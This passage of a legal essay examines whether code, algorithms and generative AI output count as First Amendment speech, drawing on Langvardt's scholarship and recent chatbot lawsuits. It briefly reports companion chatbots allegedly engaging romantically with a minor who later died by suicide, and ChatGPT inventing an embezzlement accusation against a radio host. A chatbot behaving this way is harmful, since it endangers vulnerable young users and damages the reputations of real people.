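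He also changed his view, or at least his emphasis, on the harm these lawsuits could do. In 2016 he wrote that they posed little real risk to government regulation, but by 2023 he thought that even losing arguments interfered with protecting investors, collecting taxes and fighting financial crime. Talk of "financial censorship" helps to sell coins to small investors who see themselves as resisting the state. It also lets lawyers ask for narrow readings of financial statutes, since courts prefer to interpret a law in a way that avoids deciding whether it is constitutional. Langvardt therefore wanted judges and agencies to reject the arguments in language that investors could understand.

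In *Software is Speech*, Van Valkenburgh and Pieper (2026) draw on agency law to continue the industry's case. They argue that brokers and bankers must register because they hold customers' money or act on customers' behalf, and that regulators should not invent such a middleman where people simply use published software. This is a good argument for a programmer who publishes a tool and has no further role in it, but a weaker one for the businesses Langvardt describes. At Uniswap, a trading service that presents itself as decentralized, one percent of the holders of voting tokens controlled 96 percent of the votes.

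### Four arguments for protecting algorithms

*Four Modes of Speech Protection for Algorithms* (2020), Langvardt's chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, considers algorithms in general and separates four arguments for protecting them that he says have little if anything to do with one another. An algorithm might deserve protection because it utters speech, because it is speech, because someone uses it as a prop or illustration while speaking, or because it is a communications technology. Lawyers who say "algorithms are speech" can switch between these arguments without noticing.

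In other articles, Langvardt rejects the claim that an algorithm is itself speech, at least as a general rule. He accepts the argument about props, which applies to both the student with his encryption paper and Wilson with his pistol.

The crypto article is skeptical of the communications argument. Some promoters had pointed out that people write artistic messages into Bitcoin's permanent record, and others had argued that digital coins might one day support a new kind of internet. Langvardt described the industry's speech arguments overall as ranging "from weak to frivolous". But his user-centered approach to platforms depends on the idea that a law can silence people by interfering with the technology they use to talk, so he would presumably take the argument more seriously for a technology that many people already use to communicate.

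Langvardt has written less about algorithms that produce speech. The crypto article includes one such case, a 2000 federal appeals decision about software that signaled when customers should buy and sell. The signals were in ordinary words, but customers were supposed to follow them mechanically. The court saw no real difference between this and a program sending the trades directly to a machine, and upheld a rule requiring the seller to register with the government.

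The decision fits Langvardt's proposed exception for "control-oriented communications". An instruction to buy that customers follow without thought exists to produce a trade, while a newsletter that gives reasons for buying leaves the decision to the reader. But the same sentence can serve either purpose, depending on who reads it, so a court would have to examine how customers behave.

### A chatbot under the four arguments

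Langvardt does not appear to have published any work devoted to generative AI (software, such as a chatbot, that produces new text, images or sound on request). His four arguments still help in thinking about the technology. The example below is an illustration, not his view.

If a state forbade companies to let their chatbots engage in romantic role play with users under 18, the claim that the software itself is speech would hardly matter, because the law would not stop anyone from publishing the enormous file of numbers a chatbot runs on. The argument about props would help a researcher who makes a chatbot misbehave in front of an audience to show parents the danger, but a court could exempt that demonstration and leave the rest of the law in force.

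The communications argument is more persuasive, because teenagers use chatbots to write and to look things up. It would be a strong objection to banning chatbots for minors altogether, but this law leaves nearly all of those uses untouched.

The remaining argument is that the chatbot utters speech, and the state could easily lose on that point. The law singles out words by their subject, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny if the words are somebody's speech.

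Langvardt's work on code helps least with chatbots. A gun file contains instructions for a printer, while a chatbot's sentences are in plain English and address a person. The idea of control-oriented communications would separate some uses of AI from others. An AI system is controlling a machine when it instructs a bank's software to move money, but its output looks far more like speech when it tells a lonely teenager that it loves him, whether or not anyone means it.

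### The dispute over AI output

The Supreme Court has addressed the problem only in passing. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, Justice Barrett imagined a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it determine which posts qualify. She asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice in that case. The Regulatory Review notes that Justice Alito expressed a similar doubt about moderation by AI.

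Salib (2024) argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating when a chatbot produces text. The software has no constitutional rights. Its makers designed it to produce almost any statement, including many they have never thought of, and the user did not write the answer. Salib wants room for laws against serious dangers, such as AI help with biological weapons, and argues that these laws have to limit what AI systems may tell people.

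Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) reach the same result in *Intentionally Unintentional*. They argue that the models have no intentions, so their output is not speech and users cannot claim a right to receive it as speech.

In reply, *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, first argues that AI companies make expressive choices when they select training data, set a model's objectives and decide what it will refuse to do, and that *Moody* protects these choices as editorial control. The argument works well for a company's decision that its chatbot will not write racist jokes, but less well for a particular sentence that nobody at the company expected the chatbot to write.

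Barthold also argues that Americans, as listeners, have a right to encounter ideas and judge them for themselves, whatever the source. This argument is stronger because it does not require showing that AI output has an author. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected people who wanted to receive Communist propaganda from abroad, without asking whether the foreign publishers had any constitutional rights. Atkinson and colleagues could answer that those publishers were at least human and meant what they wrote. The Supreme Court has not yet decided whether that matters.

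Lower courts have barely begun to consider whether AI output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. Lyons (2026) recounts in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that in May 2025 the judge said she was "not prepared" to hold that a language model's output is speech. *The Listener’s First Amendment*, in a Columbia University undergraduate law review, explains that she let claims about defective design and failure to warn go forward, treating the chatbot as a product for those claims without holding that it is one.

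FIRE argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that a higher court should take up the question at once. The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeals court could rule. Lyons thinks many chatbot answers are protected speech and expects the question to come up again.

Also in May 2025, another judge treated a chatbot's words much like a publisher's. ChatGPT had generated a false story that a radio host was an embezzler, and he sued OpenAI for defamation. OpenAI won, partly because the host was a public figure and could not show that the company had published the falsehood knowingly or recklessly. The First Amendment imposes that requirement, and the judge could apply it without deciding whether software can speak.

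Some of the disagreement is about what juries should be allowed to punish. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, the law professor Eugene Volokh notes that *Romeo and Juliet* portrays teenage suicide romantically, and says a jury should not decide whether that was reasonable. A lawyer for families suing chatbot companies finds it repugnant that a child might have a constitutional right to be groomed by a machine. Mary Anne Franks of George Washington University Law School notes that classifying the output as speech would not settle the case, since the Constitution does not protect all speech.

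Courts could follow Franks and use those existing exceptions, which apply to people and chatbots alike. If they instead treat all chatbot output as speech and relax the general test so that parents can sue, they will be doing what Langvardt warned about in 2016, and a later plaintiff could ask a jury to apply the relaxed test to a play.
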